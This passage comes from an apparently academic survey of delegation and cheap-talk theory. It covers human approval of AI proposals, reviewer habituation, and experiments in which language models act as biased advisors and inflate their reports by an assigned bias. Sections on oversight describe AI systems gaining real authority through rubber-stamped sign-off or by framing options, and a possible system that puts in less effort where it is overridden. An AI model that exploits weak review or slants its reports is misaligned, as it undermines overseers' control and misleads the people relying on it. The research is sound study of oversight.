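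At a congruence of 0.9, the same overload raises her payoff from 0.416 to 0.428, because she gains more from the agent's extra initiative than she loses from the higher cost and weaker control. She could not get this benefit by promising to check less, because he would expect her to check anyway. Aghion and Tirole remark that a boss cannot credibly commit to playing golf, but she can take on more subordinates than she has time for. In their model, the best number of subordinates always exceeds the number at which adding one more would break even if everybody's behaviour stayed the same.

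Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can begin investigating only after the agent has proposed a product, each day of delay loses a day's sales, and her chance of learning the truth starts at 10% a day. Ignoring discounting, if congruence is 0.5, she should approve without investigation any product that will be obsolete within 10 days. If congruence is 0.9, the limit is 90 days. An agent with a project the principal would dislike may therefore be tempted to propose it late, although doing so could make her suspicious.

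If several owners share the profit, each has less to gain from investigating and may leave it to the others. Suppose two equal partners each have a disutility of effort of E² and congruence is 0.5. The chance that at least one of them learns the payoffs is 0.31, compared with 0.43 for a single owner, and the agent's chance rises to 0.34. Two owners can instead be more likely to learn the payoffs than one if each can investigate with little effort up to a limit, because the second owner then adds much more checking. If the superiors also disagree, the agent may play them off against each other, or he may face more vetoes.

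Bonuses also raise the agent's real authority. They give the agent a reason to investigate and leave the principal with a smaller share of the profit, and so less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters ran the mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in the high-technology ones.

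A patient principal can also build a reputation for overruling her agents only in important matters. This resembles the informal delegation that Alonso and Matouschek analyse. It differs from rubber-stamping because she lets the agent's project go ahead even though she knows she would prefer another.

### Stopping a project afterwards

A principal may let the agent act without prior approval but keep the power to stop him later. Suppose his project would earn her nothing, her own would earn her either 0.5 or 1.5, and stopping a project already under way costs her 1. She intervenes only if her own project would earn 1.5. The agent has more initiative than if he needed her approval first, but less than if she could never intervene. Aghion and Tirole compare this with the impeachment of a president and the takeover of a badly run company.

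The principal's loss from stopping the agent protects him here. If that loss were close to zero, she would reverse every decision she disliked as soon as she understood it, and he would be in the same position as an ordinary subordinate.

### Why a subordinate keeps information back

An agent may start with a hint that would make the principal's own investigation easier, such as which candidates are worth examining. If he shares it, she is more likely to learn the payoffs. When she holds formal authority and learns them, she picks her favourite, which gives him βb. If she doesn't learn them, he can expect eb. He therefore shares the hint only if β is greater than e.

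In the example above, a subordinate therefore keeps a small hint to himself when congruence is below about 0.27. An agent with formal authority would share it at any congruence, because he uses the principal's findings only when he has none of his own. A principal who keeps control can thus lose information from the agents she trusts least. At high congruence, the subordinate can be the one who shares more. If passing on the hint takes some trouble, a well-informed agent with formal authority may not bother, whereas a subordinate may still want his superior to be well informed.

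### Human sign-off on AI proposals

Many organisations let an AI system propose an action and require a person to approve it. The person has formal authority, but the system has real authority to the extent that she approves its proposals without examining them. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that lack these conditions "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have enough time, expertise and authority.

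The system may also choose which options the person sees. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a principal who investigates learns about every project, whereas a manager who carefully studies the three options on her screen may never think of a fourth.

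Park tested how much a user can sway a model's recommendations. Each of 20 business dilemmas had a cautious option and a commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or continue and monitor the contamination. Park then added pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy, and counted how often models that had favoured the cautious option switched to the commercial one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B switched in 67% of cases before its alignment training and in 9% afterwards. GPT-5 mini switched in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%.

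Park concludes that companies which buy such systems are delegating twice, because the vendor has already fixed limits that the company can't see or renegotiate. The experiment is good evidence that training makes recommendations hard to change, at least in these small models, but weaker evidence about authority, since no managers took part. A recommendation that is hard to change gives a system real authority only if the manager fails to look elsewhere. Some owners would also welcome a system that keeps recommending caution when a manager mentions bankruptcy.

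Reviews of computer code show approval more directly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI coding agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

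Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to grow more trusting would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. In the Aghion–Tirole model, however, the principal should investigate less as the agent becomes better aligned or better informed, because her effort satisfies (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E). Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The fall in comments therefore fits both explanations, and the study has no measure of code quality that could distinguish them. Even at the end, the reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes at each review, so most of them were not approving code automatically.

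The reviewer is often an employee with less at stake than the organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself or give it to an AI system and decide how carefully to check the result. In the paper's main numerical setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and 14 to his employer's, while failure subtracts 6 and 12. Suppose that the effort of doing the task himself reduces the worker's payoff by 2.5 and the employer's by 30% of that amount, and that he is too poor at spotting the AI's mistakes for checking to be worthwhile. He gets 2.0 if he does the task and 3.1 if he passes on the AI's work unchecked. The employer gets 6.75 in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

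The worker in this example is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in checking ability can lead a worker to switch from one way of working to another, so one employee may check carefully while a colleague who is almost as good at checking doesn't check at all.

If shallow review is a sensible response to the time and effort that review takes, telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making verification easier, which in the Aghion–Tirole model lowers g_P and raises E. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several other measures, including making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it.

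### Dividing decisions between people and AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI system to the model in a different role, working on the principal's behalf. The AI learns the payoffs with probability E, without effort, and then recommends her favourite project. The partially aligned party is a human agent, such as a truck driver who wants to drive through a friend's town for lunch. The principal gives the final decision to either the AI or the human agent.

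The human chooses his effort as Aghion and Tirole's agent does. He investigates until (1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI decides, and until (1 − βE)b = g′(e) if he decides. He therefore works less when the AI has authority, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". A more capable AI reduces his effort in both cases.

A better AI can therefore leave the principal worse off. Suppose the payoffs are 1, the human's congruence with her is 0.9 and his effort costs e²/2. Without an AI, he always learns the payoffs and she gets 0.9. If she brings in an AI that learns them 80% of the time and gives it the final decision, his chance of learning them falls to 20% and her payoff falls to 0.836. By Athey and colleagues' formula, she prefers having the AI only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

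This result depends heavily on how well the human does alone. If his effort costs e² instead, he learns the payoffs only half the time without an AI, and she gets 0.45. Giving any AI the final decision then raises her payoff, however unreliable the AI is, and the 80% one raises it to 0.818. The loss of human effort is a serious objection mainly when a mediocre AI displaces an excellent expert who is easily discouraged.

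Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a principal might want:

- A replacement AI decides, and she wants it to be as good as possible.
- An augmentation AI advises a human who decides, and she again wants it to be as good as possible.
- An unreliable AI decides, but she deliberately holds its performance down so that the human keeps investigating.
- An antagonistic AI advises a human who decides, and she biases it towards projects he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid needing its recommendation.

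The last two are interesting but of little importance for now. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 directly addressed who holds decision authority.

An AI system can also change what people tell their superiors. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who may ask the board for help with a problem she cannot solve, but asking suggests low ability and raises her risk of dismissal. An AI she can consult privately gives her an alternative to asking the board, so she tells the board less. The shareholders' best response is to choose a friendlier board that monitors her less. Giving the directors an AI as well undoes this only if it helps them considerably more than it helps her.

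### Whether an AI needs authority in order to investigate

When the AI is the partially aligned party, the model's description of the principal still mostly applies. Her attention is limited, and she checks less when she is busy or rushed, or when she has come to trust what she receives.

It is more doubtful that the agent's half of the model applies to AI systems. A human subordinate holds back because the effort is his own and the reward depends on his project going ahead. An AI system's effort is largely computing time, which its user pays for and can increase by asking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed drafts by another. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, and they stated how common errors were. With its authority unchanged, the reviewer made more lookups when the stated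 error rate was higher, though not in the exact pattern the theory predicted. This is one model on one simple task, but changing a number in a memo seems unlikely to have the same effect on a discouraged employee.

If an AI system investigates equally hard whoever decides, the main argument for giving it formal authority disappears. The principal could keep the decision, make the same effort she would have made after delegating it, and be better off by Ee(1 − α)B. Overloading the principal also no longer has the benefit of motivating the agent. At a congruence of 0.9, halving the principal's cost of effort from 2E² to E² lowered her payoff because the human agent made less effort. When the agent's effort is fixed, reducing her cost can only help her.

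There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, training could give a system something like the subordinate's motive. If developers reward it for proposals that reviewers accept, it may learn to put less work into cases where the reviewer usually overrides it. Second, approval takes no time or effort in the model, since an uninformed principal can say yes at once. Real approvals interrupt people and delay work, which is a large part of why users of deployed agents relax their permission settings.

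A subordinate's reason for withholding information does not depend on effort being unpleasant. He withholds it when he expects to do better if the principal stays ignorant. A system that favours one outcome over another would have the same reason, however much computing time it had.

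## Laboratory tests with human subjects

The models above describe people who work out each other's incentives correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested these models by paying volunteers to play the same games. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the exact bias, which outsiders rarely know in a firm or a committee.

### Over-communication

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tests a version of the Crawford–Sobel game in which the state is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender sees the state and names one or more of these numbers, and the receiver then chooses an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to equal the state plus his bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Dividing these biases by 10 puts them roughly on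 the scale of the standard example.

| Bias | On the standard scale | What the best equilibrium reveals | Predicted correlation between state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | the exact state | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | whether the state is at most 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.20 | whether the state is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.40 | nothing | 0.00 |

As in Wolitzky's example, gaps between the states make full honesty an equilibrium at the smallest bias.

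As the theory predicted, messages carried less information as the bias grew. But senders revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more. Experimenters call this over-communication. It was clearest at a bias of 4, where messages should have carried no information. When a sender said "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%, and it averaged 3.25. This suggests that some senders told the truth and others added their bias of 4 to it. A receiver who knew these frequencies would have chosen about 3 instead of 5.

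Average payoffs were nevertheless close to the equilibrium predictions. Cai and Wang think this is because subjects were paired at random. An exaggerating sender sometimes faced a receiver who believed him and sometimes one who discounted his message heavily, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The subjects showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Making the sender's information unreliable did not noticeably change the results, so simple deference to experts is unlikely to explain them.

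### Advice against limited delegation

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, let managers choose between hearing advice and delegating within limits. A manager and a worker have three possible projects, and only the worker sees which of four states has occurred. The manager's payoff comes first in each cell:

| State | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
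|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The two agree completely in states 1 to 3. In state 4 she wants A, he wants C, and B is a compromise. Alignment, q, is the probability that no conflict arises.

If the worker always picks his favourite permitted project, the manager expects:

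- 10 + 250q/3 from permitting all three projects
- 80 − 50q/3 from permitting A and B
- 120 − 280q/3 from permitting only A

Full delegation is therefore best when q is above 7/10. When q is between 12/23 (about 0.52) and 7/10, she should rule out C. Below 12/23, she should permit only A, which amounts to deciding without him.

Advice is harder to predict. A worker who admits to state 4 gets project A and 10 points, so he would rather claim that the state is 2 or 3. For values of q between about 0.47 and 0.77, there is an equilibrium in which he mixes the two claims. A manager who hears "3" then chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. Claiming "3" therefore earns him 80 points on average, the same as he gets from B by claiming "2". At q = 0.6 this equilibrium gives the manager 75.3 points, compared with 70 from the best delegation set. Dessein's model has no equilibrium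 like this, because the principal always has a single best response. If the parties don't find the mixed equilibrium, delegation does at least as well as advice. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction of how the choice between advice and delegation should vary with q.

The subjects were 466 people at the University of Amsterdam, in two waves, the first in 2014. Each kept one role throughout and met a new random partner every round. They played 20 rounds with advice, 20 with delegation and 20 in which the manager first chose between the two. Every row below except the share of managers who delegated comes from the first two blocks.

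| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of permitted projects | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Managers permitting three | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Managers permitting two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| Managers permitting one | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| Workers admitting to state 4 | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Link between state and message (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Link between message and project (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
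| Manager's gain from advice, in points | 23.0 | 9.6 | −3.5 |
| Manager's gain from delegation, in points | 21.2 | 0.9 | −9.5 |
| Managers who delegated when they had the choice | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The gains are relative to ignoring the worker and always choosing A.

Managers tightened their limits as alignment fell, though less than the theory predicts. At q = 0.4, they still permitted at least two projects in 58% of cases. Workers mostly used their freedom selfishly. When all three projects were available in state 4, they chose C at least three quarters of the time, leaving the manager with 10 points. Workers rarely punished managers for limiting them. When a manager had ruled out C and state 3 occurred, the worker could punish her by choosing A, which gave both of them nothing, but workers did this at most 10% of the time.

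When advising, workers told the truth or recommended the project that was best for both at least 92% of the time in the three states without conflict. In state 4, where interests conflicted, they nearly always claimed that the state was 2 or 3. In the standard equilibrium at q = 0.4, workers convey no information and managers always choose A, so both links in the table should have been zero.

The managers' earnings from advice came close to what the mixed equilibrium predicts, a gain of 24.1 points at q = 0.75 and 11.3 at q = 0.6. The behaviour behind those earnings fitted the equilibrium less well. At q = 0.75, workers in state 4 were predicted to claim "3" 91% of the time but did so 54% of the time. At q = 0.4, where conflict was common, managers trusted the workers too much and would have earned more by ignoring them.

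When managers could choose whether to delegate, the share who did so did not change significantly with alignment (q), but what they delegated did. They gave the worker full discretion in 29% of all cases at q = 0.75, but in only 3% at q = 0.6 and 1% at q = 0.4. In some later rounds, managers could choose only between advice and full delegation, and they delegated 15% of the time at q = 0.6 and 6% at q = 0.4.

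The first wave supplied all the data for q = 0.75 and the second all the data for q = 0.4, and the message rules differed between the waves, which weakens these comparisons. But both waves included q = 0.6, and the main patterns also appear within each wave. The fall in delegation from 37% to 29% could still be a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

### Managers who keep the decision

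Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, compared two games in which a principal chooses between full delegation and cheap talk. In one game, delegation is worse than communication, even if the messages are uninformative. Principals almost always kept their authority, and agents told the truth. In the other game, the only equilibrium with communication is babbling, and delegation is better. Significantly more principals delegated than communicated in this game, but a sizeable minority kept their authority.

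The principals who kept control may have had a good reason. Lai and Lim attribute their choice to a belief that the agent would not be fully strategic and would reveal something useful, as some agents did. If people reveal more than they would in equilibrium, Dessein's case for delegation is weaker, and keeping control is a smaller mistake or not a mistake at all.

The Amsterdam results support this reading. At q = 0.6, managers earned significantly more with advice than with delegation, so the 65% who kept the decision mostly chose the more profitable option. Managers who earned more from delegation in earlier rounds delegated more later, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.60. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found no significant link between delegating and managers' answers to questions about control, power and authority.

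Other experiments suggest that some people do value control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) used a game based on the Aghion–Tirole model and found that principals often kept authority even when they would have earned more by giving it up. The party in control also tended to put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in less. The hope of getting good advice does not explain well why principals kept control, because subordinates who held back effort made keeping it even less profitable. A taste for control therefore probably accounts for some under-delegation, but the choices in Amsterdam can be explained without it.

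### Why advisors reveal so much

People may over-communicate because they dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of misreporting to the Crawford–Sobel model. This cost could come from conscience, the risk of an audit or the work of falsifying figures, and it rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

Suppose the bias in the standard example is 0.1 and a false report lowers the advisor's payoff by the square of the distance between his claim and the truth. In one equilibrium, he exaggerates by close to 0.1 in most states, and the principal subtracts the exaggeration and learns the state exactly. He keeps exaggerating because she expects it and would take an honest report of 0.5 to mean that the state was about 0.4. He doesn't exaggerate further because the extra loss from lying would cancel his gain from a higher action.

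The advisor can't claim a state higher than 1, so he reports 1 whenever the state is above about 0.86, and the decision maker can't tell those states apart. Her expected loss is still only about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk and 0.01 under full delegation. Kartik finds that in this kind of example, once the penalty for lying is large enough, advice can beat delegation however large the conflict of interest is.

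A dislike of lying leads to reports that are inflated but informative, which is roughly what experimenters see. But the other main explanations predict inflated reports too. In Ottaviani's example with naive clients, the advisor inflates his figures even though he does not dislike lying. Senders who reason only one step ahead also inflate, because they expect the receiver to believe them and so name the action they want. To separate these explanations, experimenters need evidence about why people send the messages they do.

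People lie less than they profitably could when no other player is involved. *Delegation Based on Cheap Talk* (Zhang and Bayer, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 90 studies in which people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. It is less clear that this honesty carries over to strategic games.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, ran an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. In one of their games, a sender sees whether a colour is blue or green and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. If the colour is blue, both players want the same action. If it is green, the receiver's best action gives her 80 points and the sender only 10, so he prefers a safe action that gives each of them 50. In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing, takes the safe action and earns 50, but receivers in the main treatment averaged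 57.6.

Senders in that treatment worked in pairs. Before choosing a message, each wrote to his teammate what he expected the receiver to do and which message the pair should send. Given those expectations, 85% of messages were the most profitable available. Of the written explanations, 95% showed concern for payoffs and only 6% showed a wish to be truthful for its own sake. Few senders expected the receiver to ignore their message, as she would in equilibrium. Most of the truthful messages therefore came from senders who expected to earn more by telling the truth.

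The same students rolled two dice and reported the lower number, earning more for higher reports. Of those who were honest about the dice, 89% avoided an outright lie about the colour, compared with 75% of the others. But many of the honest students did so by sending the vague message that it was "either blue or green", and they were not significantly more likely than the others to name the true colour. These results seem to show a mild reluctance to say something false, which a sender can satisfy without revealing much.

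Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found a similar reluctance. At q = 0.6, workers who could make only factual statements admitted to the conflict state in 15.7% of cases, while those who could only recommend projects did so in 2.5%. In a separate game, where the sender always gained by overstating a number, 34% of workers never lied. How much a worker lied in that game was barely correlated (0.10) with how often he lied in the conflict state. People who refuse to lie when lying would always benefit them may still be willing to lie occasionally to someone they usually help.

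Level-k models assume that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead. The simplest senders tell the truth, the simplest receivers believe them, and players at each higher level respond as well as possible to the level below. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their subjects as one of these types. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had Taiwanese subjects play a five-state game and a simpler three-state game, and results were closer to equilibrium in the three-state game. This difference makes sense if people have trouble thinking several steps ahead, but a dislike of lying doesn't obviously explain it.

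The level-k account only partly fits the Amsterdam data. It predicts that a worker who reasons far enough will expect managers to distrust the claim "3" and choose A, and will therefore avoid that claim even when the state is 3. But more than nine in ten workers made the claim in that state.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof prefer the explanation that some managers believe whatever they hear. If more than a tenth of managers do, a strategic worker in state 3 does better by reporting the state truthfully than by accepting project B and 10 points. Strategic workers then tell the truth in all three states without conflict, so messages keep their ordinary meaning for everyone, and advice can be useful even to managers who don't believe everything they hear.

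Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof call the required minority modest, but their formulas suggest it is larger at q = 0.4. In the equilibrium that fits best there, only credulous managers choose C after hearing "3". Managers who had chosen to hear advice chose C after 33% of "3" messages, which suggests that about a third were credulous. Their responses to "2" imply a share of nearly 40%. If 12% of workers are also unwilling to lie, the formulas predict that workers in state 4 will claim "2" in 56% of cases and "3" in 32%. The observed figures were 62% and 26%.

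That is a fairly good fit for a simple model, and it is not absurd that a third of managers would be credulous, since 47% followed every message in the separate lying game. But those who did were only slightly more likely to follow claims of "2" or "3" in the main game (a correlation of 0.11), so the explanation fits the group as a whole but does not identify which managers are credulous.

Of these explanations, limited strategic reasoning has the most direct support, because Lafky and colleagues recorded senders' expectations and their reasons for acting. This explanation overlaps with credulity, since the simplest receivers in a level-k model are credulous by definition. Dislike of lying seems to play a smaller part in games where both sides can respond to each other, at least when the messages come from a fixed list. People lie less in free conversation, and Brandts and Cooper (2025) found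 that managers who kept control did well with free-form chat because their agents rarely lied.

### How much of the theory survives

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of cheap talk experiments. Subjects transmit less information as preferences diverge, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but the experiments provide little or no support for the partition equilibrium itself. Senders add something to the true number instead of sorting the states into intervals, and receivers could learn more from this than the equilibrium allows.

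The comparisons between high and low alignment are therefore much safer to use than the exact thresholds. A principal can expect better advice from a better-aligned advisor and can reasonably give him more freedom. She should not assume that an advisor whose bias exceeds 1/4 of the range is useless, or that delegation must beat advice whenever the formulas rank it higher. Both conclusions depend on advisors being as strategic as the model assumes, and most people in these experiments were less strategic than that.

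Results with more than one advisor are mixed. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) had two biased committee members inform a legislature, and both members' information improved its decisions. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders compete to influence one receiver, who did not know their preferences. These senders also over-communicated at first, but they exaggerated more and more over the experiment, and communication began to break down. Cai and Wang's pairs showed no such trend over 31 rounds, so extra honesty may not last as long when advisors compete and the principal doesn't know what each one wants.

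## Language models as biased advisors

Language models in the advisor's role inflate the true number as these human subjects did, but they do it far more exactly.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the advisor in the standard example. In each prompt, they told the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias and its assigned payoff, and asked for one short message without explanation. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. At the four positive biases, the most informative equilibrium has seven, four, three and two intervals, respectively.

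The prompts came in three wordings. One only stated the payoffs, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and the third called it an advisor and said that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers used the same 200 randomly drawn states for every combination of model, bias and wording. They started with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and fixed this plan of 12,000 messages before collecting any data. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Two more prompts, described below, and a repeat of Claude Sonnet 5 at a higher reasoning effort brought the total to 39,569 calls. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls, so the researchers left it out of the averages.

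For each combination, Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the state from the number in the message. They treated its predictions as the principal's actions, instead of having a person or second model read the messages. They fitted the line on four fifths of the messages, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. Their principal is therefore a listener who has seen many earlier messages from the same advisor and learned the true state each time.

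### How much the messages revealed

The researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal bins to compare messages with the equilibrium. Before the principal hears anything, she faces 20 equally likely possibilities. Normalized mutual information, their measure, is the share of this uncertainty that the message removes on average. A message that always identifies the right bin scores 1, and one unrelated to the state scores 0. A message that reveals which half of the range contains the state scores 0.23, because it halves the possibilities once, and getting from 20 bins to one takes a little over four halvings. A message that reveals which tenth contains the state scores 0.77.

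| Bias b | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Principal's loss in the best equilibrium | Principal's loss with the models' advice | Principal's loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | below 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0011 | 0.0064 |
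| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 | 0.0144 |

The losses with the models' advice are approximate because they come from the advisor's median loss, as reported by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, which should exceed the principal's loss by roughly b².

At a bias of 0.12, an equilibrium advisor would reveal only whether the state is above or below 0.26, while the models revealed slightly more information than they would by naming the tenth of the range that contained the state. This also reverses Dessein's ranking of delegation over advice, because a principal who had learned to interpret these models' messages would do better to use their advice and keep the decision than to delegate it.

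In most messages, the models stated a single number, the true state plus the bias, and they never used intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and at a bias of zero, every model reported the true state.

Asking for honesty made almost no difference to how much the models revealed. It also cannot have stopped the inflation at a bias of 0.01, since a third of the messages came from the honesty prompt and nearly all the messages were inflated. It is unclear whether the models were lying. They were told that the receiver would choose an action after reading the message, so a bare "0.52" could be a false report of the state or an honest recommendation of the action the advisor wants. The difference matters for judging a model's honesty, but the principal can learn the same amount from the number either way.

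The models revealed less information as their bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, but probably for a different reason. An advisor who always added exactly b to the state would reveal almost as much at a bias of 0.12 as at 0.01. The decline therefore suggests that the models followed this rule less strictly at larger biases. Some departures are hard to avoid near the top of the range, where the state plus the bias exceeds 1, the highest action available. Those departures alone would add only about 0.0001 to the principal's loss at a bias of 0.12, so most of her loss must come from elsewhere.

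### What the message is worth to different listeners

Suppose the state is 0.40, the bias is 0.12 and the model reports 0.52. A principal who knows that the model adds its bias to its reports subtracts 0.12, chooses 0.40 and has zero loss. The model's loss is 0.0144, the same as if it had reported 0.40 and been believed, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

A principal who takes the number at face value chooses 0.52 and loses b², or 0.0144. She keeps formal authority, but her choice and her loss are the same as under full delegation.

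Many users will be between these two, suspecting a bias without knowing its size. If such a user subtracts d when the true bias is b, her loss is (b − d)², so any discount between zero and 2b is better than none. At a true bias of 0.12, a guess of 0.2 reduces her loss from 0.0144 to 0.0064. If the model's offset were as steady as it was at the smallest bias, she could work out the right discount from a single case in which she later learned the true state. Without such a check, she may not know there is a bias to correct, because the companies that deploy a model usually write its instructions and users don't see them.

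A principal who relied on the theory could do worse than one who believed every message. If she assumed that an advisor with a bias of 0.12 can convey only "low" or "high", she would treat a message of 0.52 as "high" and choose 0.63. Even if she sorted every message into the correct interval, her average loss would be 0.035, more than twice the credulous principal's.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

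Hasani Balyani and colleagues then tested whether the models could produce equilibrium messages at all. In an extra prompt, they told each model that equilibrium communication divides the range into ordered intervals, and gave the number of intervals at the given bias. The model still had to work out the boundaries.

The reasoning models often stated a correct interval containing the true state. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27% to 64%, and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 45%. None of the four other models exceeded 0.5% at any bias. The boundaries GPT-5.5 used could be very accurate. At a bias of 0.04, they were estimated at 0.1803 and 0.5118, compared with 0.18 and 0.51 in equilibrium.

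A model could pass this test by recalling a textbook formula and inserting the number of intervals stated in the prompt. The researchers therefore ran another prompt in which that number was too high by two, so no equilibrium with that many intervals exists. At a bias of 0.12, for example, they asked for four intervals, the lowest of which would need a negative length. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2% of messages at any bias. GPT-5.5 tended to comply with labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success may have come from either calculation or recall.

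**An error in reading the messages.** The first analysis of these prompts gave nearly the opposite result. The original method took the first number in each message and fitted one line to all of them. That worked when every message was a bare number, but with the extra prompt the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the method put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80% of its messages, but the method scored its information at 0.17 and detected only two intervals.

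Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by treating each kind of message separately, for instance by reading an interval as its midpoint. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The percentages above come from their direct comparison of each message's text with the true intervals, which used no statistical model. They also found a mistake in the formula for counting intervals, which could never return more than two, however many the messages contained. The original results were consistent with each other, so they would not have revealed the decoding error. Anyone who measures a model's honesty through a fitted listener therefore has reason to read a sample of the raw messages first.

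With the errors corrected, the reasoning models appear able to communicate strategically but unlikely to do so by default. None of them used the equilibrium intervals without the extra prompt, even though they correctly named both parties' preferred actions in 41 of 45 cases in a separate check, which suggests they could identify the conflict.

### Why vagueness did not pay

The models had no incentive to be vague in this test, so it does not show whether they would be honest when honesty worked against their interests. The simulated principal learned what a model's messages meant from the messages themselves and adapted to whatever code the model used. This put the model in the position of an advisor who has committed in advance to a way of reporting, and the best policy for such an advisor is to reveal everything. At a bias of 0.12, the advisor's loss is 0.0144 under full revelation and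 0.0496 under the equilibrium intervals. Accordingly, the prompt that supplied the number of intervals raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note this limitation and propose, as the next experiment, a test in which vagueness benefits the advisor.

The test also omits the step in which the advisor inflates his reports further once the principal discounts them. In the Crawford–Sobel model, this step makes full honesty collapse. Each message in the test stood alone, and the models were given no information about how the principal would respond. A human sender who thinks only one step ahead would also add b once. A model might behave differently after being shown that the principal had discounted its recommendations.

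The conflict of interest was also only a sentence in a prompt. Nothing happens to a model when the principal chooses the wrong action, and its messages show how it plays an assigned part. This is reasonable evidence about a sales assistant whose operator has told it to favour expensive products. It is much weaker evidence about a preference acquired in training, which might not come with a stated number to add and which the model might not describe when asked.

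The eight models do not include the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The gap between the reasoning models and the others suggests that newer systems would construct the equilibrium intervals more easily, but it provides little evidence about whether they would use them.

### Advisors that learn inside the game

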